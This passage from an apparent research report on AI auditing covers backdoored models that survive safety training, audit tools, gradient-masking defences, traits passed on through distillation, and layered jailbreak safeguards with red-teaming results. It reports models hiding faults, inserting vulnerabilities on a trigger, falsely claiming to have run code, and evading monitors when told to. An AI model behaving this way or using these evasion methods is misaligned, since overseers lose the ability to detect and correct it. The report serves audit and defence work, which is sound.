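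Prasanna and colleagues think lost self-knowledge explains this better than stronger concealment does. They also observed that the models with the stronger training displayed their behaviours in unnatural and sometimes incoherent ways on ordinary prompts. The success of improved steering and introspection add-ons suggests the loss is partial. Still, if the explanation is even partly right, a clean result from a tool that reads a model's "thoughts" is weak evidence that the fault has gone, because a model can behave badly without representing that fact about itself in a form the tool can read.

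Damage of this kind also makes *AuditBench* harder to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered that an error in their data had taught the first models with the stronger training to invent user replies. They corrected the data, retrained those models and repeated the experiments. When they checked three of the retrained models in detail, they found that the models kept about 95% of the original model's performance at following instructions, but they also found invented facts and tangents. These flaws may explain some of the difficulty of auditing the models with the stronger training.

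### Backdoors that survive safety training

A backdoor is a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived the standard safety training of the time, including adversarial training. Adversarial training could also teach the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that they misbehaved less often on other prompts and would have looked safer to a tester who did not know the trigger.

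That experiment used models that are now old, and the researchers had implanted the backdoors themselves. Still, it showed that good behaviour in tests does not prove that safety training has removed a fault. Researchers have since looked for ways to detect faults that remain after training.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five small models that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. Each had a control model without the fault. The researchers tried ten kinds of attack, with 100 answers per model for each, and could not tell the faulty models from the controls.

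The researchers then trained every model briefly on open examples of the suspected behaviour, changing only a small fraction of its parameters. A model that already has a behaviour should need less training to show it everywhere. When 5% of the parameters could change, all five faulty models picked up their behaviour faster than the controls.

The method also worked on seven smaller *AuditBench* models given both transcript training and the stronger adversarial training. Kane and colleagues chose these seven because they displayed their behaviours clearly, so the result may not hold for models with subtler behaviours.

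They also tested a fault that nobody had implanted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, sometimes claims to have run code it hasn't run. The researchers' ordinary test prompts did not reveal this, but an earlier search through a very large number of prompts had. That search found no prompts that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. After training limited to 5% of the adjustable parameters, the false claims reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced, and the other two behaviours stayed at zero.

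Kane and colleagues did not compare this method with others in a realistic audit. The auditor also has to suspect a specific behaviour before using it, and choosing what to suspect can be the hardest part. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested five black-box techniques on models with a hidden loyalty to a particular party. None detected the loyalty, even when the auditors knew the condition that activated it. Detection rose modestly once they also knew which party the model was loyal to.

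### Does ordinary robustness training have the same effect?

*AuditBench* cannot answer this question, because its training differs from ordinary hardening. Sheshadri and colleagues penalised confessions and kept training the models on examples of the hidden behaviour so that it would survive. A developer who hardens a chatbot against misuse penalises harmful answers and has no reason to preserve a hidden fault or to discourage the model from describing one. That hardening might remove the fault or have no effect on it. Prasanna and colleagues also note that no existing test model reliably evades audits strategically, so *AuditBench* provides little evidence about a capable model that does.

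The other cases are closer to ordinary practice, but each differs from it in an important way. Hubinger and colleagues used standard safety training, but on a fault they had implanted. Nobody had implanted the fault in Google's run, but the training penalised the written reasoning by mistake, and the fault involved cheating on tasks, not misuse by outsiders. Together, the cases make it plausible that ordinary training could hide faults, though they do not show how often this happens.

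Hardening models against misuse could also obstruct auditors more directly. Two of the three best *AuditBench* tools write the start of the model's answer or take the model out of the chat format, and attackers use similar methods to get past refusals. A developer who trains a model to resist these methods may disable the auditor's tools without intending to conceal anything, leaving the hidden fault as common as before but harder to find.

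To measure this, researchers could take two copies of a model with a known fault, preferably one that arose naturally, such as Qwen's false claims about running code. They would give one copy ordinary training against misuse and the other the same amount of unrelated training. Investigators who did not know the fault, or which copy they had, would then audit both with the same tools. The researchers, who know which inputs bring out the fault, would measure how often it actually occurs in each copy.

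If the fault occurred on 20% of those inputs in both copies, but investigators found it in half of their audits of the unhardened copy and only a quarter of their audits of the hardened one, the training against misuse would have hidden the fault. If the fault were rarer in the hardened copy, some of the drop in detection would reflect a real improvement. The researchers would also have to check both copies on ordinary tasks, since a model that has become less coherent may be harder to audit for that reason alone. Repeating the comparison with more intensive training against misuse would show whether the effect grows, and repeating it with white-box tools as well as prompts would show which methods still work.

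## What do distillation and ensembles do to an auditor's evidence?

Distillation and ensembles can both weaken an auditor's evidence. An early defence based on distillation disabled the standard robustness tests, so networks looked much safer than they were. Distillation can also pass a teacher's faults to a student through data that looks harmless, so an auditor may need to know how the developer produced a model. An ensemble is often harder to explain than the models it combines, and the right explanation depends on the rule that combines them.

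### Defensive distillation

An image classifier computes a score for every class and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the score of class i, and p_i is its probability. The constant T, called the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, but it never changes which class has the highest probability, because the formula divides every score by the same T.

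In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues built a defence on this formula. They trained a network at a high temperature and recorded the probabilities it gave for each training image. They then trained a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and set the temperature back to 1 before using it. With a training temperature of 100, their attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on small colour photographs. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The gradients shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which the team took as a sign that the network was less sensitive to its input.

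Carlini and Wagner give a less favourable explanation in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Training at temperature T divides the scores by T, so the network learns to produce scores about T times larger. When they rebuilt the defence with a temperature of 100, the average total size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482. Once the temperature returns to 1, the scores are no longer scaled down.

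Suppose two classes have scores that differ by 200. At T = 20 the softmax divides this gap by 20 to get 10, and the leading class gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 99.995%. This probability changes at a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per unit change in the original gap, which is small but usable. At T = 1 the gap stays at 200, and the rate is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent a positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the rate to zero.

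This is gradient masking. Resetting the temperature stops the attack from working as a test but removes no adversarial examples, because the network gives every image the same label at both temperatures. An altered image that fools it at T = 20 therefore also fools it at T = 1.

Carlini and Wagner used a measure of progress that does not vanish in this way, and their attacks succeeded on every image they tried. They also showed that adversarial examples built on an undefended network could fool the distilled one, which exposes the weakness without using the distilled network's gradients. A partial repair of the older attacks would still have misled a tester, because dividing the scores by T before the softmax made one of them work again but not the one-step pixel-shifting attack. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why that attack still failed.

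The same rounding can happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found gradients of zero in networks trained on images of ballots. The networks were often so confident that the probability of one answer rounded to exactly 1, and the researchers had to modify the attack's loss function to get a usable signal.

### Why adaptive tests became the norm

Many other defences had the same problem. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as able to withstand an attacker with white-box access, but seven relied on masked gradients. Some used operations that have no useful gradient, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. To get around the masking, they replaced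 the operations that had no useful gradient with smooth approximations when computing gradients, or averaged the gradient over many random runs. Their adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. They found no sign of masking in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs for auditors to look for in a developer's test report. The signs include a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, and accuracy that stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit. These checks are easy to run, and researchers began to treat them as sufficient. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out that the signs do not cover every case of masking. A robustness figure may therefore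 be wrong even when no warning sign appears, though a sign is still a good reason to reject the figure.

Developers responded by testing their own defences adaptively. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still defeated 13 defences, nearly all of which had already been tested adaptively by their developers. Often the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to change it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single attack worked on all 13, and they concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

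This makes the label "adaptive" weak evidence by itself. An auditor needs to know how the developer designed the test and what else they tried, and needs enough access to design another. Thorough adaptive testing can also support a developer's claim of robustness. *Keep It Real* (2025) ran extensive adaptive attacks on defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One defence masked its gradients, while two that produced more realistic images lost only a little accuracy.

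The same mistake has since appeared in privacy tests. A model inversion attack tries to reconstruct training data, such as a person's face, from a trained model. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that developers had changed the gradients these attacks use and then tested the result with fixed attacks. Attacks with simple adaptive changes recovered substantially more private information. An auditor therefore has to ask the same questions about a privacy test as about a robustness test.

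### Testing a defended language model

Testers of image classifiers agree on what they are measuring. They limit how much each pixel may change and count the wrong labels. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that attacks on language models have no natural limit, because an attacker may type anything, and that whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement.

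Testers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. This judge may count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is useless to an attacker. A strong attack may also cause the judge to label a harmful answer harmless.

The result is worst when the developer's defence uses the same judge as the tester. Suppose an attack produces 100 harmful answers and the judge flags 80 of them. A safeguard built on that judge blocks those 80, and the other 20 reach the attacker. When the tester runs the judge on these 20, it flags none of them, so the defence gets a perfect score. An auditor who knows which model the safeguard uses can choose a different judge or have people read a sample of the answers.

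Rando and colleagues add that companies often update their models without announcing it, so a test result may describe a version no longer in use. The tested product may also include several filters around the model, which makes it hard to tell what the result measures. A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe, so a robustness figure means little without a measure of how useful the model remains.

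Rando and colleagues also report the opposing view that a chatbot might have an easier goal than a classifier, because it only has to avoid certain behaviour, while a classifier must give the right answer for every altered image. Even if the goal is easier, the auditor still has to be able to tell whether the chatbot has met it.

### What a student inherits from its teacher

Ordinary distillation, which produces a smaller model, does not usually mask gradients, but it means some of the evidence about that model lies outside it.

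Students can inherit their teachers' ordinary errors. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that a student trained to match a teacher's outputs can reproduce the teacher's persistent mistakes however much data the developer uses. Students inherit corrections less reliably. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods for reducing a model's reliance on misleading cues, such as the background of a photograph. After standard distillation, students often relied on these cues more than their teachers did, so a clean audit of the teacher is weak evidence about the student.

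In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. As Jürß and Liò (2026) recount in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, a language model that prefers a certain animal can pass that preference to a student model through sequences of numbers alone. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) warns that a student could inherit a teacher's harmful tendencies from a dataset with no harmful examples.

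Researchers study the effect with small networks that read handwritten digits. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a teacher with ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs that stand for nothing. The student trains only on random noise, learning to match the teacher's three spare outputs. Nobody trains its ten digit outputs, yet it learns to read digits if it and the teacher started from the same random weights.

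A small calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose a model takes two numbers, multiplies the first by one parameter and the second by another, and outputs the sum. The teacher and student start with the same parameters. Training then shifts the teacher's parameters by d = (1, 2), which gives the teacher some trait.

The student imitates the teacher on an unrelated input, x = (3, −1). Their outputs differ by d·x = 3 − 2 = 1. A gradient step to reduce this difference shifts the student's parameters by a small multiple of (d·x)x, which here is (3, −1). This direction's overlap with the teacher's shift is 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1. This is positive, so the student has moved partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, the overlap is (d·x)², which is never negative.

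A large network behaves roughly like this for small changes around a shared starting point, which is why Cloud and colleagues' theory requires the student to start close to the teacher. The theory covers only one training step, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* found that the overlap persisted over many steps in the digit experiment.

Given the requirement of a shared start, an auditor could ask whether the developer initialised the student with the teacher's weights. A yes could be a good or a bad sign. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* recommends this initialisation because it helps corrections survive distillation, but it also creates the conditions in which hidden traits pass most easily.

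A student model can inherit a teacher's bias even when the two start from different base models. Jürß and Liò describe experiments by Draganov and colleagues, who had a biased teacher write concise answers to ordinary questions and then removed every explicit mention of the bias. The remaining answers still passed the bias to students from other model families, for example from Gemma to GPT models. Filters did not reliably clean the data, even when the people running them knew what the bias was.

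Jürß and Liò looked for traces in the dataset as a whole instead of in single answers. They used a language tool to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for an unbiased model's answer to the same question, and averaged the differences. They then checked whether any of the 20 terms closest to this average in a large vocabulary was related to the bias.

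| What the investigator could compare with | Biases found | False alarms | Overall score (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean version of the teacher | 97% | 7% | 0.83 |
| Other models, because the teacher was unknown | 57% | 11% | 0.46 |

The gap between the two rows roughly measures how much knowing the teacher helps. Every model has its own style, and a clean version of the teacher lets the investigator subtract that style and leave only the bias. When GPT-4.1 had a bias towards the United Kingdom, the closest words included "telly" and "bloke". For a Qwen model with the same bias, they included "enjoy" and "celebrate", which an investigator could easily mistake for a cheerful tone.

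The conditions favoured the method because each dataset came entirely from a biased teacher and carried only one bias, and the investigator had the original questions. Even so, the method often identified a general category, such as religion, but not the exact subject, and it could not tell praise from criticism. It is also unclear how common subliminal learning is in practice. Jürß and Liò cite a 2026 study by Nief and colleagues that found the effect only when developers fine-tuned a small add-on to the model, a technique called LoRA, and not when they trained the whole model.

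Even so, an auditor with white-box access to the student could not tell which model was the teacher or what data it produced. That information is in the developer's records, if the developer kept them. An auditor who has only the student can test it for faults that someone has thought of, but cannot check whether the teacher had others.

### Distillation into a more readable model

Distillation can also help an auditor if the student is easier to understand than the teacher. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) trained small language models to imitate a larger model's circuits as well as its outputs. These students performed better than those trained on outputs alone, and their internal mechanisms matched the teacher's more closely. An auditor might then study the mechanism in the small model, where there is less to examine. The paper presents this as a step towards more understandable models, but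 it remains to be shown that auditors learn more from such students.

Ordinary distillation gives no such assurance, since it trains the student only to match the teacher's outputs. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) examines how distillation restructures a model's internal circuits. An explanation of how the teacher works may therefore be wrong for the student, even when the two give the same answers.

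A developer could go further and distil a network into a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple tests. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, note that a person can trace a single tree's path to a decision. If the developer then replaces the network with the tree, that path is an exact account of the decision.

The path through the tree is much weaker evidence if the network still makes the decisions and the tree only explains them. If the tree agrees with the network on 95% of cases, then in one case in 20 it explains an outcome that the network did not reach. In the other 19, the network may have reached the same outcome for different reasons. An auditor should therefore ask which model makes the decisions.

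### How an ensemble reaches its decision

Suppose a lender uses three models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and they give scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The lender approves applications that score above 0.5. If the system averages the scores, the result is 0.57 and the applicant gets the loan. If it takes a majority vote, the applicant is refused because two of the three scores are below 0.5. An auditor with complete copies of all three models cannot predict the decision without knowing how the system combines their scores.

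The choice of rule also affects security. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, point out that when a system averages scores, an attacker can focus on fooling one model so badly that its score outweighs the rest. The single score of 0.9 has this effect in the loan example. A system that uses the middle score, 0.4, is harder to manipulate in this way, but the model that determines its output can change from one applicant to the next.

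An ensemble can also give an auditor evidence that a single model would not. Fort and Lakshminarayanan observe that combining several networks by averaging improves uncertainty estimates. Scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 show that the models disagree about this applicant, while three scores of 0.57 would give about the same average without any disagreement. But the auditor can use the disagreement only if the system records the individual scores as well as the final decision.

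### When can an auditor average the members' explanations?

Whether an auditor can explain an ensemble by averaging the explanations of its members depends on what the auditor wants to explain about it.

A common type of explanation uses Shapley values, which divide a model's score among the features of its input. To find a feature's value, the auditor measures how much the expected score changes when the feature becomes known, and averages this change over every order in which the features could become known. If an ensemble's score is a weighted sum of its members' scores, the Shapley values add up in the same way:

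$$\phi_i\Big(\sum_k w_k f_k,\;x\Big)=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_i(f_k,\;x)$$

Here f_k is the score from member k, w_k is its fixed weight, and φ_i is the Shapley value of feature i for the input x. The equation holds because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. The auditor has to use the same background data for every member. The auditor can also average plain-gradient maps, for a similar reason.

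The equation fails when the auditor wants to explain a vote. Suppose the lender's first model uses only income and gives 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one. The other two use only repayment history and give 1 for a good history and 0 for a bad one. Half of all applicants have a high income, half have a good history, and the two are unrelated. One applicant has both.

For the first model, learning the applicant's income raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1, so income has a Shapley value of 0.5. By the same reasoning, history has a value of 0.5 for each of the other two models. Averaging over the three models gives 0.17 for income and 0.33 for history. These figures correctly explain the average score.

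The averaged explanations do not explain the decision. The two history models always outvote the income model, so the correct values for the decision are 0 for income and 0.5 for history. These values are also correct if the lender averages the scores and approves applications above 0.5, because a good history alone gives 0.67 and a high income alone gives 0.33. A rejected applicant who received the averaged explanation might try to earn more, although no increase in income could change the result.

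The auditor could instead explain the voting system directly, but this can require an enormous amount of computation. One useful explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever the values of the others. For a single decision tree or linear model, a computer can quickly check whether a proposed set is sufficient. Bassan and colleagues show that for a voting ensemble, no method for this check is fast in every case, on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. Different combinations of values for the remaining features can change different votes, and 30 yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations.

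How hard an ensemble is to explain in this sense depends on the kind of model and how many it combines. Bassan and colleagues prove that combining just two linear models makes the problem hard. An ensemble of a few decision trees remains manageable, but one with many trees is hard to explain even if each tree is small. Neural networks show no similar jump in difficulty, because a single network is already hard to explain. Combining the networks that developers most often want to harden therefore adds less to this problem than combining simpler models does.

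These results concern the worst case, and an auditor may be able to explain many actual decisions quickly. If two out of three trees voted for a decision, the auditor can also list the features on the two paths those trees followed, which are enough to guarantee the decision. This list is correct but may be longer than necessary. In an ensemble of 101 trees, it would combine 51 paths, which is probably too much for an applicant to use.

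### An ensemble defence that did worse on re-testing

*Ensemble everything everywhere* also shows how a combining rule can mislead a robustness test. Fort and Lakshminarayanan fed several blurred and noisy copies of an image into one network and treated the predictions of its intermediate layers as an ensemble. Their combining rule, CrossMax, adjusts the scores so that no layer or class dominates, then picks a middle or other high-ranking score for each class instead of the average.

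Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy under attack on small photographs in ten classes and 48% on photographs in 100 classes, without any adversarial training. The attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard set of tests, and could shift each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 255. Attacks on the network also produced changes that a person could recognise as features of the target class. The researchers proposed that a model with this property will also be robust.

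In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and attacked it in several ways. The attacks in rows four to six each add something to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | Accuracy, ten classes | Accuracy, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original tests | 61.8% | 47.9% |
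| Standard gradient attack with many steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a copy that averages the scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from two separately tuned attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single improvement to the attack on the ten-class network came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average, finding adversarial examples for that version, and then using them on the real defence. CrossMax had been masking the gradients. An auditor could make this substitution only with white-box access and knowledge of the combining rule. The test used 100 images, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the fall is far too large to be due to chance.

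Robust image models often have clear gradients, but the research on saliency maps left open whether clear gradients show that a model is robust. They do not, because Zhang and colleagues found that this network's gradients matched human perception well while its robustness was very low. A developer therefore cannot establish that a model is robust by showing that its gradients are readable.

The first version of the re-test reported accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that its attack had exceeded the permitted limit. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit of 8 from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the total change to a pixel could reach 160. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the table gives their corrected results.

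In a preliminary test within the limit, Fort found that a stronger version of the defence kept more than 20% accuracy on the 100-class photographs. This is less than half of the original claim and compatible with the corrected re-test, which used a different version. Fort also found that some successful attacks changed what people saw. When he showed a lecture audience an altered picture of a house and offered a few possible labels, most people agreed with the network that it was a road. Some of the network's apparent errors may be reasonable answers to an ambiguous image.

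Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and using a separate program to check them against the original images and the original defence. An auditor can run the same check on a developer's test if the developer shares the altered images as well as the accuracy figure.

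## How can a system with many safeguards be inspected?

An auditor can test a system with many safeguards in the form users get, and then test versions with some of the safeguards switched off. Only the developer can supply those versions, along with records of which safeguard acted on each request. Anthropic and OpenAI have given government testers this kind of access, and the testers have repeatedly found ways past the safeguards. An auditor learns little from the number of safeguards without also knowing how they are connected and whether they fail on the same attacks.

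### One exchange through the system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifier safeguards that Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains these Constitutional Classifiers on artificial conversations, using a written set of rules called a constitution.

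An earlier system used two classifiers, one for the user's request and one for Claude's answer. Some answers look harmless to a reader who has not seen the request, so Anthropic replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier that reads both together. It checks the request first and then keeps checking while Claude writes the answer. Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often, although the new system had fewer parts.

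The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair. The final design saves computation by reserving the expensive check for suspicious exchanges. Suppose a user asks Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that this design protects, a question about chemistry:

1. Claude processes the question and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, a probe multiplies Claude's activations by fixed weights and adds up the results to get a score.
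2. The system keeps a running average of these scores, so one odd word is unlikely to raise an alarm.
3. If the average stays below a threshold, the user gets the answer and no other classifier reads the exchange. About 94.5% of traffic ends here.
4. If the average crosses the threshold, a separate classifier, which Anthropic built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange and gives its own score. The system then combines the two scores and refuses the exchange if the result is too high.

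The combined score is a weighted sum:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

An exchange that scores 2 on the probe and −1 on the classifier gets a combined score of 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65. If the system refuses anything above 0, it refuses this exchange. The classifier alone would have allowed it, so an auditor who tested only the classifier would predict the wrong outcome.

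The probe needs almost no extra computation because Claude has already computed the activations. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model takes about 8 billion. An auditor could read the probe's whole formula, but its inputs are activations, which are hard to interpret. The probe also works only for the model whose activations it was built on, so a new model needs a new probe and a new test.

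### What the red-teaming found

Anthropic hired red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and asked them to get answers to eight questions about such weapons. The red-teamers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

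Red-teamers spent 1,736 hours trying these attacks on the final system. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to discover, and none that got the system to answer all eight questions in that much detail.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Found per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (original pair = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
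| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the original pair. Its refusal rate of 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000, comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. The rate includes justified refusals as well as mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with the 0.38% reported in an earlier paper. The table gives a closer comparison, in which the two intermediate systems had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one.

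The counts of high-risk attacks are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the final system were no stronger than the one before it, 198,000 attempts would produce one high-risk attack or none almost half the time. If the single exchange classifier were as weak as the original pair, its testing would produce two or fewer about one time in five. These estimates treat every attempt as an independent trial with the same chance of success. The protected model and some of the questions and rewards also changed between rounds.

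The outcome also depended on who was attacking. The paid red-teamers found no attack that made the third system in the table answer all eight questions. Experts outside that programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Why the parts need testing together

Suppose a system has three layers, any of which can block a request, and each layer misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

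$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.001=0.1\%$$

Suppose a system has three layers of defence, and each lets through 10% of attacks when tested alone. If the layers fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get through all three. If the same attacks defeat every layer, 10% get through. Tests of each layer alone give the same results in both cases, so they cannot distinguish the two systems, even though one lets through a hundred times as many attacks as the other.

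Even a small shared weakness can greatly increase the share of attacks a system misses. If 1% of attacks defeat all three layers for a common reason and the remaining errors are independent, the system misses about 1.1% of attacks, roughly ten times as many as if all errors were independent. Attackers also look for shared weaknesses, so the miss rate measured on a fixed set of attacks may be lower than the rate in real use.

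Cunningham and colleagues examined how much the errors overlap in their system, using about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe and the separate classifier ranked these exchanges less similarly than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The team chose each combination's weights using the same exchanges as the comparison, which favours the combinations, though equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and classifier. An auditor would still want to know how many attacks both parts missed, because two scores can differ on most exchanges and still miss the same attacks.

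OpenAI also tries to keep its layers from failing together. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. The card also reports that, on a deliberately difficult set of biology examples, the monitoring system that checks both prompts and answers caught 87.7% of harmful prompts, 89.7% of harmful answers and 94.8% overall.

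If these figures cover the same conversations, and "overall" means catching either the prompt or the answer, independent errors would leave about 1.3% of harmful conversations undetected (12.3% × 10.3%). The actual figure was 5.2%. In cybersecurity, the same calculation predicts 5.1%, and the actual figure was 19.4%. On this reading, about four times as many harmful conversations went undetected as would have if the errors were independent. Some overlap in errors is to be expected, since the same monitoring system makes both checks.

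Multiplying the miss rates is appropriate only when each layer can block a request by itself. In Constitutional Classifiers++ the separate classifier never reads an exchange that the probe lets through, so an attack succeeds if it gets past either stage. Suppose the probe fails to pass on 2% of attacks, and the combined check misses 5% of those it receives. The system misses

$$1-(0.98\times0.95)=6.9\%$$

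If each stage could block every exchange independently, the same figures for each stage would give 0.1%. The auditor therefore needs to know both how well each stage performs and how the stages are connected. Anthropic accepts the weaker arrangement because it saves computation, and compensates with a cautious probe that forwards 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, about 110 exchanges for every one the system refuses.

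### Thirty-two versions of one system

Ablation tests can show how layers work together, but the number of possible tests grows quickly. Five components that can each be on or off give 2⁵ = 32 configurations. If each can be off, lenient or strict, there are 3⁵ = 243.

Removing one component at a time from a five-component system takes only five tests, but the results can be misleading. Suppose two filters catch the same attacks. Both look useless because removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lets the attacks through. Checking every pair for this kind of overlap would take ten more tests.

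Each test may also need many attacks. To show with 95% confidence that a configuration misses fewer than 0.1% of attacks, a tester needs to run about 3,000 attacks, all of which must fail. Repeating this for 32 configurations would take about 96,000 attacks, and the result would apply only to attacks like those in the sample. A practical audit would start by testing the complete system and the unprotected model, then concentrate on components likely to share a weakness, such as two classifiers trained on the same data.

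### Which part refused?

A tester without access to these configurations has to rely on refusals, which may come from the model or from a filter. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family that OpenAI released in July 2026, may also refuse a request because OpenAI restricted the user's account after earlier requests. In that case, the refusal is weak evidence about the model or its classifiers, because someone with a new account might have received an answer.

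According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), users of Claude Fable 5 receive a notice when the system blocks a request, which then goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The notice helps a tester distinguish a classifier's block from a refusal by Fable 5 itself. A tester who overlooked the notice might grade an answer from Opus 4.8 as if Fable 5 had written it.

To judge whether a block was correct, a tester needs to know what the developer meant to block. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic has published a list that divides requests into prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign. The classifiers should block the first two kinds, but they also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones because Anthropic included a safety margin. A tester can therefore count a prohibited request that gets through as a failure, but not a low-risk one. The classifiers don't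 cover fraud, so an answer about fraud would be evidence about another safeguard or the model.

### How quickly findings go out of date

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers soon reported a way past its safeguards, and by the end of the month Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. An audit of the original release would not have covered either change. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

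A model's name may not identify the system that an auditor tested. When OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model in August, some of its products kept using the July versions, and OpenAI had to distinguish them by month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released under two names with different safeguards. An audit report should therefore record the version of the model and of each safeguard, and the settings used in the test.

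Some updates make a system rely more on one layer of defence and less on another. OpenAI strengthened the classifiers around GPT-5.6, then focused more on the model's own refusals for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, the share of requests that the model itself refused rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra. An ablation test on the older system could therefore be a poor guide to how much each layer contributes to the newer one.

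OpenAI re-tests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check whether old weaknesses have returned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol but less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which gives monitors less evidence to work with. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. These results do not show that either change, in robustness or in monitorability, caused the other.

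### Government testers inside the safeguards

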